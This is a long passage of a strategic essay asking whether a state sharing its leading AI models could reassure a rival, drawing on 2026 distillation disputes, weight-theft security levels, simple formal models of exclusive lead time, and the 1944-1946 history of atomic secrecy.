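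China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was common, including among American companies. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) also quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The two governments contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Washington says Chinese companies used distillation covertly, on a huge scale and against the developers' terms of use, while Beijing defends the technique and denies wrongdoing.

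Outsiders can't easily check the disputed part. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers. The claim is specific, and Anthropic can see its own traffic, but few others can. Anthropic and OpenAI have also lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models, so they have a commercial interest in the matter. The advisory adds detail, but not the data an independent researcher would need to measure how much distillation improved any particular model.

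If Moonshot had no access to Fable 5 before that model launched, it had 37 days to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and release K3. That might be long enough to refine a nearly finished system, but hardly long enough to build one. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports a broader allegation, that Moonshot drew on 18 American models for K2 and K3. Even if all of this is true, Moonshot probably used Fable 5 only late in K3's development.

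This dispute matters a lot for predicting the next gap, but less for estimating past ones. The measured gap of four to eight months already includes whatever distillation contributed, so a sharer doesn't need to subtract anything more for it. But if distillation explains much of China's speed, and American companies get better at preventing it, their leads will grow.

There are some signs that this is happening. Unnamed sources told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and had also slowed Moonshot. The same report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), also describes a US rule that has, since 19 November, restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot has been releasing major models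 about every six months, and expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Brookings researcher Kyle Chan says that measures against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power hit the large training runs behind new flagships. Neither barrier is complete. Developers probably can't stop distillation entirely, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), because some of the material distillers use comes from legitimate customers' conversations. Chinese developers are also working with Huawei on domestic hardware. At the end of 2026, a sharer therefore has some reason to expect a longer lead than the averages suggest, but the evidence rests largely on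 anonymous sources and delays that have only just begun.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights could end the sharer's exclusive months overnight, perhaps before the public has even heard of the model.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. These are amateurs at the first level, professionals looking for an easy target at the second, and criminal groups and insiders at the third. At the fourth level, a developer could probably withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and at the fifth, their top-priority operations. The researchers judged that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

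A model that might shift the balance of power would presumably be a top-priority target. So a leader that reached only the fourth level would be safe from a rival's ordinary spying, but perhaps not from its best effort to steal that model.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The American accusations of 2026 concern distillation, which doesn't require the weights. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a government that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet, and a victim might not notice or might prefer not to admit it. Researchers can measure how far open models lag behind closed ones because open models have release dates. Nobody outside the intelligence services can measure how soon weights are stolen, and even those services may know only about their own side's successful thefts.

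### From lags to exclusive months

The simplest way to estimate the exclusive months, $L$, is to assume that the rival always catches up after a fixed lag. If the lag is four months from release, $L = 4$ on release day and $L = 1$ three months later. A sharer that trusts CAISI's figure of eight months would start with $L = 8$ instead. Any period of private use before the release would add to $L$.

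Theft has no such timetable. Suppose that the model leaks at a steady rate of 25 per cent a month, and that after 12 months something better replaces it, so that sole use is no longer worth anything. The chance that the sharer still has sole use after $t$ months is $e^{-0.25t}$, which is about 78 per cent after one month and 5 per cent after a year. Adding up these chances over the 12 months gives the expected number of exclusive months:

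$$L = \int_0^{12} e^{-0.25t}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-3}}{0.25} \approx 3.8$$

On release day this is almost the same as the fixed lag of four months, but waiting has a very different effect. With the fixed lag, three months of waiting reduces $L$ from 4 to 1. With the steady risk of theft, a sharer that knows its model is still safe after three months can expect another 3.6 exclusive months, because the thief is no closer than before. But a sharer that cannot detect theft should expect only about 1.7 months, because there is just a 47 per cent chance that nobody has stolen the model yet.

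Real leaders face both risks at once, and the lead ends with whichever comes first. If the rival would catch up after $D$ months and thieves succeed at a rate of $\lambda$ a month, then

$$L = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda D}}{\lambda}.$$

The table gives the result on release day. The catch-up times of four and eight months match published estimates, while twelve months is the end of the model's useful life. The theft rates are invented because there is nothing to base them on.

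| Rival catches up after | No theft | Theft rate of 5% a month | Theft rate of 25% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 months | 8.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |

If theft is likely, slowing the rival's own research extends the lead only slightly. Raising the catch-up time from 4 months to 12 adds only 1.3 exclusive months at the 25 per cent rate, compared with more than five at the 5 per cent rate. A government that restricts its rival's access to chips but neglects security at its own laboratories may therefore have a much shorter lead than it thinks.

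In the original example, sharing was informative when the lead was longer than 3 months and no longer than 12. Eight of the nine values in the table fall in that range, so on those numbers the objection would usually fail on release day. But when calm was worth 30 to an aggressor instead of 12, the range started at 7.5 months, and only three of the nine values are above that. Both ranges were calculated using arbitrary units, so we can't draw firm conclusions about real states from either.

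### What the rival thinks the sharer expected

A sharer decides whether to give a model away based on the lead it expects to have, which may be quite different from the lead it would really have had. Two leaders might have identical models and both expect rivals to take a year to catch up. If one is confident in its security and puts the theft rate at 5 per cent a month, it believes that sharing means giving up nine exclusive months. If the other is resigned to theft and puts the rate at 25 per cent, it believes that it is giving up only 3.8 months, so the confident leader makes the greater sacrifice by sharing.

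The rival therefore has to work out what the sharer expected rather than use its own estimate. DeepSeek's engineers might believe they are two months behind and conclude that Washington would give up almost nothing in a handover. But if American officials rely on CAISI, they would think they were giving up an eight-month lead. Chinese analysts can read CAISI's report too, and it is a better guide to what an American handover would reveal than DeepSeek's results, even if DeepSeek's are more accurate.

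Public statements are less helpful because they give conflicting evidence about how long Washington expects its lead to last. Bessent said in September that China "can never get ahead" of the United States in AI because it distils American models. A rival that believed he meant it might think Washington expected to keep a long lead. But on the same day, three American agencies described Chinese companies extracting American capabilities on an industrial scale. After publishing that warning, the government would find it hard to claim that it had expected to keep a publicly available model to itself.

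Theft can leave the rival knowing more about the lead than the sharer does. Suppose the rival has already stolen the weights without the sharer knowing, and the sharer then hands over the model, believing it is giving up a nine-month lead. The rival receives nothing it didn't already have, but it still learns something about the sharer's intentions, because a hegemony-seeking state with the same belief would have kept the model.

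If the sharer has discovered the theft, it loses nothing by handing the capability over, and the objection applies in full. The rival may not know whether the sharer has discovered it. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the sharer knows, and an even chance that the sharer is benign. With the values from the original example, a benign state would share in either case, while a hegemony-seeking one would share only if it knew about the theft. After a handover, the rival's confidence that the sharer is benign should rise from 50 per cent to $0.5/(0.5 + 0.25)$, or about 67 per cent. If the rival were certain that nobody had noticed the theft, its confidence would rise to 100 per cent, even though the gift would be useless to it.

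## Does sharing early make it costly again?

A state that could do something irreversible with a lead of a few months would consider that lead a lot to give up. In the basic model, each month of exclusive access is worth as much as the one before. But for a state planning a sudden bid for dominance, nearly all the value might come in the fourth month, because that is when the plan works.

### When one more month makes the difference

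Suppose a hegemony-seeking state gains 100 if it has sole use of a model for at least four months, which is long enough to carry out its plan. If it has less time, it gains 1 for each month of sole use. A benign state has no such plan and always gains 1 a month. Calm is worth 12 to the benign state and 48 to the hegemony-seeking one, as in the earlier example of an aggressor that wanted time to prepare.

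| Exclusive months ($L$) | Benign state gives up | Hegemony-seeking state gives up | Who shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100 | Neither |
| 6 | 6 | 100 | Only the benign state |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Both |

With a 6-month lead, the hegemony-seeking state refuses to share because it would lose 100 to gain 48. With a 3-month lead, it would lose only 3, so it shares as readily as the benign state. When each month of lead was worth a constant 4 to the hegemony-seeking state, sharing did not distinguish the two states at any lead, given these same values of calm. With the threshold, sharing proves good intentions at any lead from 4 to 12 months.

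No government knows exactly how long its lead will last, so a rival should care less about the lead's average length than about the chance that it lasts long enough to be dangerous. A lead that will certainly last three months and one that is equally likely to last six months or end at once both average three months. But the aggressor loses 3 by sharing the first and an average of 50 by sharing the second, so it would share the first and keep the second. The benign state would share either.

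The chance that the model stays exclusive depends heavily on security. If the rival's own research needs at least four months to catch up and thieves succeed at a rate of 25 per cent a month, the chance of staying exclusive for four months is 37 per cent. Sharing then costs the aggressor about 38, so the aggressor shares. At a theft rate of 5 per cent a month, the chance is 82 per cent and sharing costs about 82, so the aggressor refuses.

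The aggressor may also doubt that its plan would work. With a certain 6-month lead, it refuses to share only if it puts the chance of success above about 45 per cent. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a chance of just over 4 per cent would be enough. People who worry about AI-enabled domination usually have a very large prize in mind, which helps the reply from timing. (These numbers leave out the war that a failed attempt might start.)

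The reply also works only if the threshold matters mainly to aggressors. If a benign state could repair every serious weakness in its power grid and military networks in four months, it might value that time at 50 and refuse to give it up for calm worth 12. Then neither kind of state would share, and the rival would learn nothing from a refusal.

### Could a few months be decisive?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could speed up all later military innovation. They think a country that alone had it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's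 critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher.

A short lead could produce such an advantage if AI systems took over AI research. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when it builds the first model that can do research by itself, and the model makes research ten times as fast. Before the rival has a comparable model, the leader makes progress that would previously have taken 40 months. The rival then speeds up too and stays four months behind, but a four-month lead is now far more dangerous because each month contains ten times as much progress.

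For this to continue, each model would have to speed up the building of the next one without waiting for people or hardware. Events in 2026 don't suggest that such a loop exists yet. Moonshot's dependence on overseas computing power suggests that hardware still limits how fast at least one strong developer can go. Its Kimi K3 also followed Anthropic's Fable 5 very closely, which would be surprising if American models were already helping their makers get too far ahead to catch.

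This is weak evidence, though. Moonshot was behind the American leaders in other respects, and a company with a working loop might keep its best model private. The fairly steady lag between open and closed models isn't very reassuring either, because the gap in capability can grow even if the lag stays at four months.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to jump extremely quickly, since other states could match gradual gains through their own projects. The new system would also have to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons. They add that developers are most likely to lose control of the system when capability jumps this fast, so an aggressor relying on it might not benefit from winning.

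James Fearon, whom Quek credits with bringing Spence's idea into international relations, doubts that anyone could meet the second condition. In his chapter in the book by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape that threat, the state would have to disarm its adversary in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence.

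A disarming attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon therefore can't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could also make the problem harder by adding decoys, isolating its command systems more strictly from outside networks, or hiding weapons in new places. A perfect missile defence would need to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, and an adversary could smuggle bombs in by other routes.

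Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, where size and skill count, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state may bid higher if it cares more about the outcome.

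If he is right, a few months of superior AI wouldn't let a state dictate to a nuclear-armed rival, and the 100 in the example is much too high. But the value the example assigns to calm may also be too high. A rival that trusts its nuclear forces has less reason to launch a preventive attack, so the leader has less reason to reassure it by sharing capabilities.

Fearon's argument allows that short leads could matter more in conventional war. He suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that defenders would benefit from time to adapt. An AI system that could protect its owner's networks while shutting down an adversary's military communications might also be very useful for a while. For a state with a limited aim, such as seizing an island, a lead of a few months could be decisive even if the state never overcame nuclear deterrence.

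A state with a four-month lead would still have to turn ideas into usable forces. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. The lead might end before the first drone left the factory. Cyberattacks need much less manufacturing, so they are probably the most likely way to exploit such a short lead.

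What sharing reveals about a government's intentions depends more on what the government thinks it is giving up than on what it actually gives up. If governments wrongly thought a four-month lead would be decisive, an ambitious one would refuse to share, so sharing would still be good evidence that a government had no such ambition. But an equally ambitious government that agreed with Fearon might share without hesitation. The rival therefore has to guess both what the sharer wants and what the sharer thinks AI can do. Hendrycks's coauthors include Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. A Chinese analyst who read their paper could reasonably conclude that some influential Americans take the idea of a decisive lead seriously, but would find it harder to tell whether the president does.

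### How early is early enough?

Suppose a developer finishes a model, keeps it in-house for two months and then releases it, and the rival would have an equivalent four months after the release. The developer has six exclusive months in all. Suppose it also finishes its next model in the fifth month. The table uses the same four-month threshold and values of calm as before.

| When the state shares | Months of sole use it has already had | Benign state gives up | Hegemony-seeking state gives up | Who shares |
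|---|---|---|---|---|
| On completion | 0 | 6 | 100 | Only the benign state |
| At release | 2 | 4 | 98 | Only the benign state |
| Once the next model exists | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both |

Waiting until release barely weakens the signal here, because by then the aggressor has gained only 2 of the 100 it hopes for. By the fifth month it has already carried out its plan, so any generous sharing with its rival would come just after it had won.

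Sharing a model on the day it is completed is also least likely to duplicate what the rival was about to get anyway, because distillation can't begin until the developer sells access. But the developer may not have finished testing the model for dangerous behaviour by then, and could give the rival a system that neither of them understands.

Another problem is that the rival knows when it receives a model but not when the sharer finished it, so an aggressor could use a model secretly for four months and then present it as new. Suppose the rival gives the sharer an even chance of being benign and thinks that three in ten hegemony-seeking states could do this undetected. A handover that looks prompt should then raise its confidence that the sharer is benign to $0.5/(0.5 + 0.15)$, or about 77 per cent, instead of 100. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would help, because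 the rival's engineers would be in the building when the model was finished.

### One gift or a standing promise?

A state loses little by giving away its current model after building a better one. It risks far more by promising to share every future model on completion, because it commits itself before anyone knows what those models will be able to do. Suppose each of the next five generations has an independent one in ten chance of making a short lead decisive. An aggressor that promptly shares one of them gives up a 10 per cent chance of a decisive lead, which rises to 41 per cent if it shares all five.

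The promise would also make calm less useful to an aggressor. In the earlier example, calm was worth 48 to the aggressor because it could share this year's model and prepare to use next year's. If it had to share next year's model too, calm might be worth only 12, as it is to a benign state. Even without a threshold, a state that valued each month of its lead at 4 would then refuse to share a 6-month lead, because it would lose 24 to gain 12.

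This assumes that the state would keep its word. An aggressor loses nothing by making the promise and can break it when a model is valuable enough. Suppose its leads over four successive generations are worth 8, 16, 32 and 64 to it, and calming its rival with each handover is worth 48. It will share the first three and keep the fourth. By then, its rival will have seen three prompt handovers and may be relaxed, even though all three were in an aggressor's interest. Any promise to share something that doesn't exist yet invites this suspicion, as Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences with the Soviet Union did.

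For the promise itself to be credible, the sharer must therefore stand to lose something by breaking it. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers if it later backs down, which fits a standing promise better than a single gift. The two states could agree to let inspectors into each other's laboratories, or rely on the same computing facilities so that neither could easily continue alone.

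Even without these arrangements, a schedule can give the rival a warning. If the sharer has promised a new model every six months and misses a date, the rival has a reason to worry. After a single gift, nobody expects another, so a state can keep its next model without arousing much suspicion. But the warning helps only if the rival gets it in time to act.

### The atomic secret, 1944 to 1946

American and British leaders faced a related choice over the atomic bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr, who learned of their secret project after escaping occupied Denmark in 1943, wanted them to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished.

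Bohr did not think the secret would last. On 7 September 1944 he wrote to President Roosevelt that physicists everywhere already knew the basic principles. He warned that any leaked information about American success, however scanty, had probably spurred other countries on, and that the victors would soon share Germany's expertise. The letter appears in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), from a Soviet physics journal. Bohr thus accepted something like step 3 of the objection, but he saw the coming loss of the lead as a reason to hurry.

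In a July 1944 memorandum, Bohr argued that an early initiative from the side in the lead should remove causes of distrust. He thought the powers could be sure of one another's sincerity only when they discussed what concessions each would make to a system of control. In a March 1945 memorandum, he added that if they waited until rival programmes were well advanced, an approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion". He later quoted both memoranda in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that Bohr thought very early consultation essential because he knew openness would be rather out of character for the Soviet Union.

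Bohr wanted the first talks to cover only how each government would respond if the known possibilities of atomic physics came true, and he did not propose handing over the bomb. The greater sacrifice would come later, when every country opened its major industrial and military projects to international control. As a signal, the first step would have involved fairly little sacrifice, and Bohr put more weight on the concessions that might follow.

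Roosevelt encouraged Bohr in August 1944. But on 19 September, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the project, code-named Tube Alloys, to seek international control of it. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr didn't leak anything to the Russians.

No American president said anything to Stalin about the bomb until it was ready. On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first test, Truman walked over to him at the end of a session of the Potsdam conference. The State Department's *Editor's Note* on the conversation quotes four accounts because nobody has found an official record. Truman remembered mentioning "a new weapon of unusual destructive force", and Stalin replying that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Admiral Leahy recalled Truman saying later that Stalin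 had shown no special interest and didn't seem to understand the remark. Stalin may have understood it very well, because Soviet spies had reported on the project during the war.

Truman's remark is a poor test of early sharing because he waited until the weapon worked, gave no technical information in any of these accounts and did not ask for talks about control. A president who hoped to use the bomb to dominate the Soviet Union could have said the same thing.

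Stimson, the Secretary of War, then opposed sharing. In *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* (Stimson), which he gave Truman three days before the conversation with Stalin, he advised going slowly on any disclosure and considering how to use the American head start to make Russia freer. Seven weeks later he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he proposed approaching Moscow directly. He suggested that the United States offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and to impound its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without unanimous consent.

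Stimson expected the Soviet Union to take four to twenty years to learn how to produce atomic bombs. He thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners when it came. He admitted that he was gambling on their good faith and might give them the bomb a little sooner, but he thought it riskier to negotiate with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". His main argument was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He hoped that trust would change how the Soviets behaved, whereas a costly signal is supposed to change what they believe about the Americans.

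His proposal was also limited. Robert Patterson, who succeeded him that month, supported it in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* (Patterson) but noted that it did not include revealing how to make the bombs. The United States would mainly have given up the freedom to use and enlarge its arsenal while it had the only one. An aggressor would have hated to lose that freedom, so Moscow could have learned something about American intentions if the Americans had made the offer and kept to it.

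In the example with steady monthly values, even a benign state stopped sharing when its lead was longer than 12 months. Stimson's advisers put the American atomic lead at 48 to 240 months. The example's numbers are arbitrary, but the comparison suggests why the atomic case is an awkward test of the objection that sharing gives up too little to reassure a rival. The United States would have given up a great deal by handing over the bomb in 1945, which is one reason nobody in power wanted to do it.

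The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, near the short end of Stimson's range. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for about four years, but it still couldn't dictate to Moscow. Stimson had already concluded by September 1945 that the bomb would not work as a direct lever for changing the Soviet system. This gives only moderate support to doubts that a short lead can be decisive, because the Americans had few bombs at first and may not have tried as hard to exploit them as a state seeking hegemony would have.

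The Americans made their most generous disclosure publicly on 12 August 1945, when the government published the Smyth Report, a history of the atomic bomb project. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the report contained general technical information but no atomic secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought people could easily learn the outline of the successful methods from newspapers, so he let the report include it. Critics replied that the outline might be the most useful part, since anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way. Soviet translators read the report closely, and their edition included a sentence about a reactor problem that the Americans had cut from their own second edition.

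Following the same logic as the leak objection, Groves released information in the report that he expected to leak anyway. Moscow had no reason to read the report as a sign of goodwill, because it came out after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and was meant to inform the American public and to limit what people who had worked on the project could discuss.

Soviet espionage went further, but the stolen information did not quickly produce a bomb. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* credits an operation in November 1945 with obtaining the information that Soviet scientists still lacked. Even if that is right, almost four more years passed before the Soviet test. Stalin played down the importance of the American bomb while pressing ahead with his own, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*.

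The United States made its formal offer in 1946. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, published that March, government advisers proposed disclosing information in stages, starting with what other governments needed to judge whether international control could work. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after a system of control was operating. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first, and the two countries never reached an agreement.

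Disclosure in stages protects a benign state from being cheated, because it can stop if the other side doesn't cooperate. But it puts the step that reveals the most about the state's intentions last. A United States seeking hegemony could have gone through the early stages with little sacrifice and found a reason to stop before it lost its bombs. Soviet officials had only an American promise that the last stage would come, and they would have had to accept foreign inspectors in the meantime.

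The failure of the Baruch Plan fits Bohr's warning that a late approach would look like coercion. It fits equally well with the view that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever anyone offered him. The Americans could have tested these explanations against each other only by approaching Moscow in 1944, which they did not do. Bohr may have been right about the value of an early approach, but the history can't confirm it.

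A Soviet refusal in 1944 wouldn't have settled much about AI either. Bohr proposed starting with a conversation, and a government that learned how to build a bomb still had to produce the uranium or plutonium. But a state that already has enough computing power could use model weights the same week it receives them.

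## Does a leaked copy give a rival as much as a full handover?

A rival that obtains a model's leaked weights can run the model but may not be able to repair it or build the next one. The reply from completeness relies on this difference between a leak and a full handover.

### The parts of a capability

Suppose the sharer's best model is very good at finding flaws in software. Users give it a program and get back a list of flaws, so they see only its behaviour. That behaviour depends on the model's weights, which the developer produced with its own training methods and data. Software tools around the model let it open files, run programs and try again after a mistake. The developer also employs people who know how to train such a model and has enough computing power to run thousands of copies at once.

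What the rival gets depends on the kind of leak.

| Part | Distillation | Another company's open release | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Some of it | That of a comparable model | All of it |
| Weights | None | Those of the comparable model | All of them |
| Training methods and data | Some data | Whatever the company publishes | None |
| Tools around the model | None | Sometimes | None |
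| Skilled staff | None | None | None |
| Computing power | None | None | None |

A spy who can copy the weights may also be able to copy code and documents, so the last column shows the least they would get.

The table omits independent catch-up because a rival that builds an equivalent model by itself must already have all six parts. The reply that a handover is more complete than a leak is therefore stronger when the rival would otherwise have stolen or imitated the model than when it would have built its own.

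### How good are the copies?

Early attempts to imitate a model by training on its answers worked poorly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the copies learned its fluent, confident style but were weak on facts. Copying one narrow skill worked much better than trying to copy everything.

Distillation methods have improved, but small copies still fall well short of the original. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes a small open model, the student, that learned to use websites from a closed model, the teacher. The teacher rewrote the student's failed attempts in the student's own style, and the student trained on the corrections. The student improved a lot but succeeded only about half as often as the teacher. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports a similar ratio on 44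 unfamiliar tasks, of which the teacher solved 20 and the student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another.

How much a model learns from another model's output depends on how much of the reasoning that output includes. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small model solved 3 per cent of a set of school maths problems after training only on questions and answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on worked reasoning from commercial models. On a harder set, its score rose only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full text, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning for this reason.

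A thief with a model's weights can learn more than a distiller, who trains a student model on the original's text, because the weights also reveal the probability the model gave each possible next word. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the difference on four maths contests. The original model, or teacher, averaged 56 per cent, and the student averaged 16 per cent before training. Plain training on the teacher's text raised the student to 17 per cent, while training on the teacher's probabilities raised it to between 33 and 35 per cent. The paper also proposes a more elaborate method that uses only text, so a distiller may be able to do better than plain training.

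All these student models were small, and a large developer should get more out of the same material. A student can even outperform its teacher. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Anthropic's Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus models, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from them. But Anthropic had full access to both models, which a foreign competitor would not have.

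Tests of leading open models are a better guide to what a rival state could get without a handover. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table compares GLM-5.2 with two closed Anthropic models that were already in use when it was released.

| Test (per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
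|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school maths | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Moving software to another programming language (private test) | 42 | 61 | 80 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's software | 21 | 38 | 57 |

"Behaviour" is too broad a category because some skills leak much sooner than others. A rival that wanted to break into computers would have gained a lot from a handover of Mythos Preview, while one that wanted a model for exam questions would have gained nothing.

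Skills that a developer blocks may leak last. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a distiller can't collect good answers to them. If that is right, a full handover would include the skills that the rival could not have distilled, which are the ones that would matter most in a conflict.

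The evidence for this is mixed. American agencies say Z.ai also relied on distillation, yet CAISI found the company's GLM-5.2 only about four months behind on cyber skills, a smaller gap than it found overall. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also finds that the gap may be shrinking on some long attack exercises. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one set of these exercises. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and K3 has since solved some too.

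### What a copy doesn't teach

Copied answers are only the start of training a strong model. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the big gains come later, when the model attempts tasks that a computer can check and learns from its own successes. The developer has to create a wide range of tasks, make the checks reliable and keep the model from being rewarded for cheating. The developer can't copy any of this from another model's answers. Lambert agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a developer still has a huge amount of work left after the first round of training on copied answers.

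Even choosing what to copy takes skill. Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller, unexpected one may work better. In one *Interaction Scaling* experiment, student models learned from the same 37 recordings of a teacher model at work, but with different limits on reasoning length. They solved between 6 and 44 per cent of 18 hard tasks, depending on the limit. The best limit suited the student's ability to stay coherent rather than the teacher's.

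Beren and Lambert both conclude that Chinese developers owe less to distillation than their critics claim. Both have a professional interest in the matter, since Beren's company distils models and Lambert has helped to build open ones. But their reasoning is plausible, and it weakens the reply from completeness. If copied answers can't produce a model like K3, Moonshot must already have good methods and skilled staff, so it would get less that was new from an American handover than a state with no serious AI developers would.

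Some methods are public anyway. Lambert has compared the training recipes that open developers publish, and the one for Z.ai's GLM-5 lists each stage in order. But none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted for a September 2026 report came with the full data recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A competitor can therefore read an outline of the training but still has to work out the data. Critics of the Smyth Report thought that an outline of the bomb project was the most useful thing the Americans could have published, and the same might be true of an outline of AI training.

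People may also have tacit knowledge, which they can't fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with American bomb designers. The designers had physics textbooks and powerful computer programs, but they also relied on judgement acquired by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with nuclear test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, some of this knowledge would be lost, and later designers would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

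The early bomb programmes support their view. Soviet scientists had a stolen description of the American design, but they took longer to test a copy than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, still needed more than five years after deciding in 1947 to build a bomb. Both countries also had to build factories and produce plutonium, so these delays don't show how much a lack of tacit knowledge slowed them.

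The argument carries over to AI only in part. Unlike a bomb design, which is a set of instructions, weights are a finished product that a thief can run without knowing how they were made. AI researchers can also test many ideas on small models within days, whereas a bomb designer might have waited months for a nuclear test. Their work leaves behind code, logs and messages that a spy could copy. Tacit knowledge probably matters most in the largest training runs. These are too expensive to repeat often, so someone has to judge in advance whether an idea that worked on a small model will work on a big one.

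A thief can use this year's model almost as well as its developer can, but may be unable to build next year's. Even running a model well can take a little know-how. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on CAISI's maths tests without a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai.

A leak doesn't supply computing power. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for running it needs at least 64 AI chips. A report relayed by Tom's Hardware therefore describes the model as open but not runnable by most who hold it. A government can easily find 64 chips, but it would need many more to search all its enemies' networks at once or to train a successor. Much of that training consists of the new model's own attempts at tasks, and Interconnects points out that another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

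### Adding up the parts

The cost of a handover can be written as a sum. If part $i$ would have stayed exclusive for $L_i$ months, and each of those months is worth $v_i$, the state gives up

$$C = \sum_i v_i L_i.$$

For simplicity, this example counts weights and tools as part of "behaviour", and data and staff as part of "methods". Suppose a benign state values each exclusive month of behaviour at 0.4, methods at 0.3 and computing capacity at 0.3, and a hegemony-seeking state values each four times as highly. These monthly values total 1 and 4, as in the original example. Behaviour would stay exclusive for 3 months, methods for 10 and computing capacity for 24. Both states value calm at 12.

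| What the state shares | Benign state gives up | Hegemony-seeking state gives up | Who shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1.2 | 4.8 | Both |
| Behaviour and methods | 4.2 | 16.8 | Only the benign state |
| Behaviour, methods and computing capacity | 11.4 | 45.6 | Only the benign state |

Sharing only the behaviour reveals nothing, as the objection predicts. Adding the methods makes the handover informative, even though the model itself would have leaked within three months anyway. The objection assumes that everything leaks at once. If everything leaked after three months, the two states would lose 3 and 12 by sharing the full package, and both would share it.

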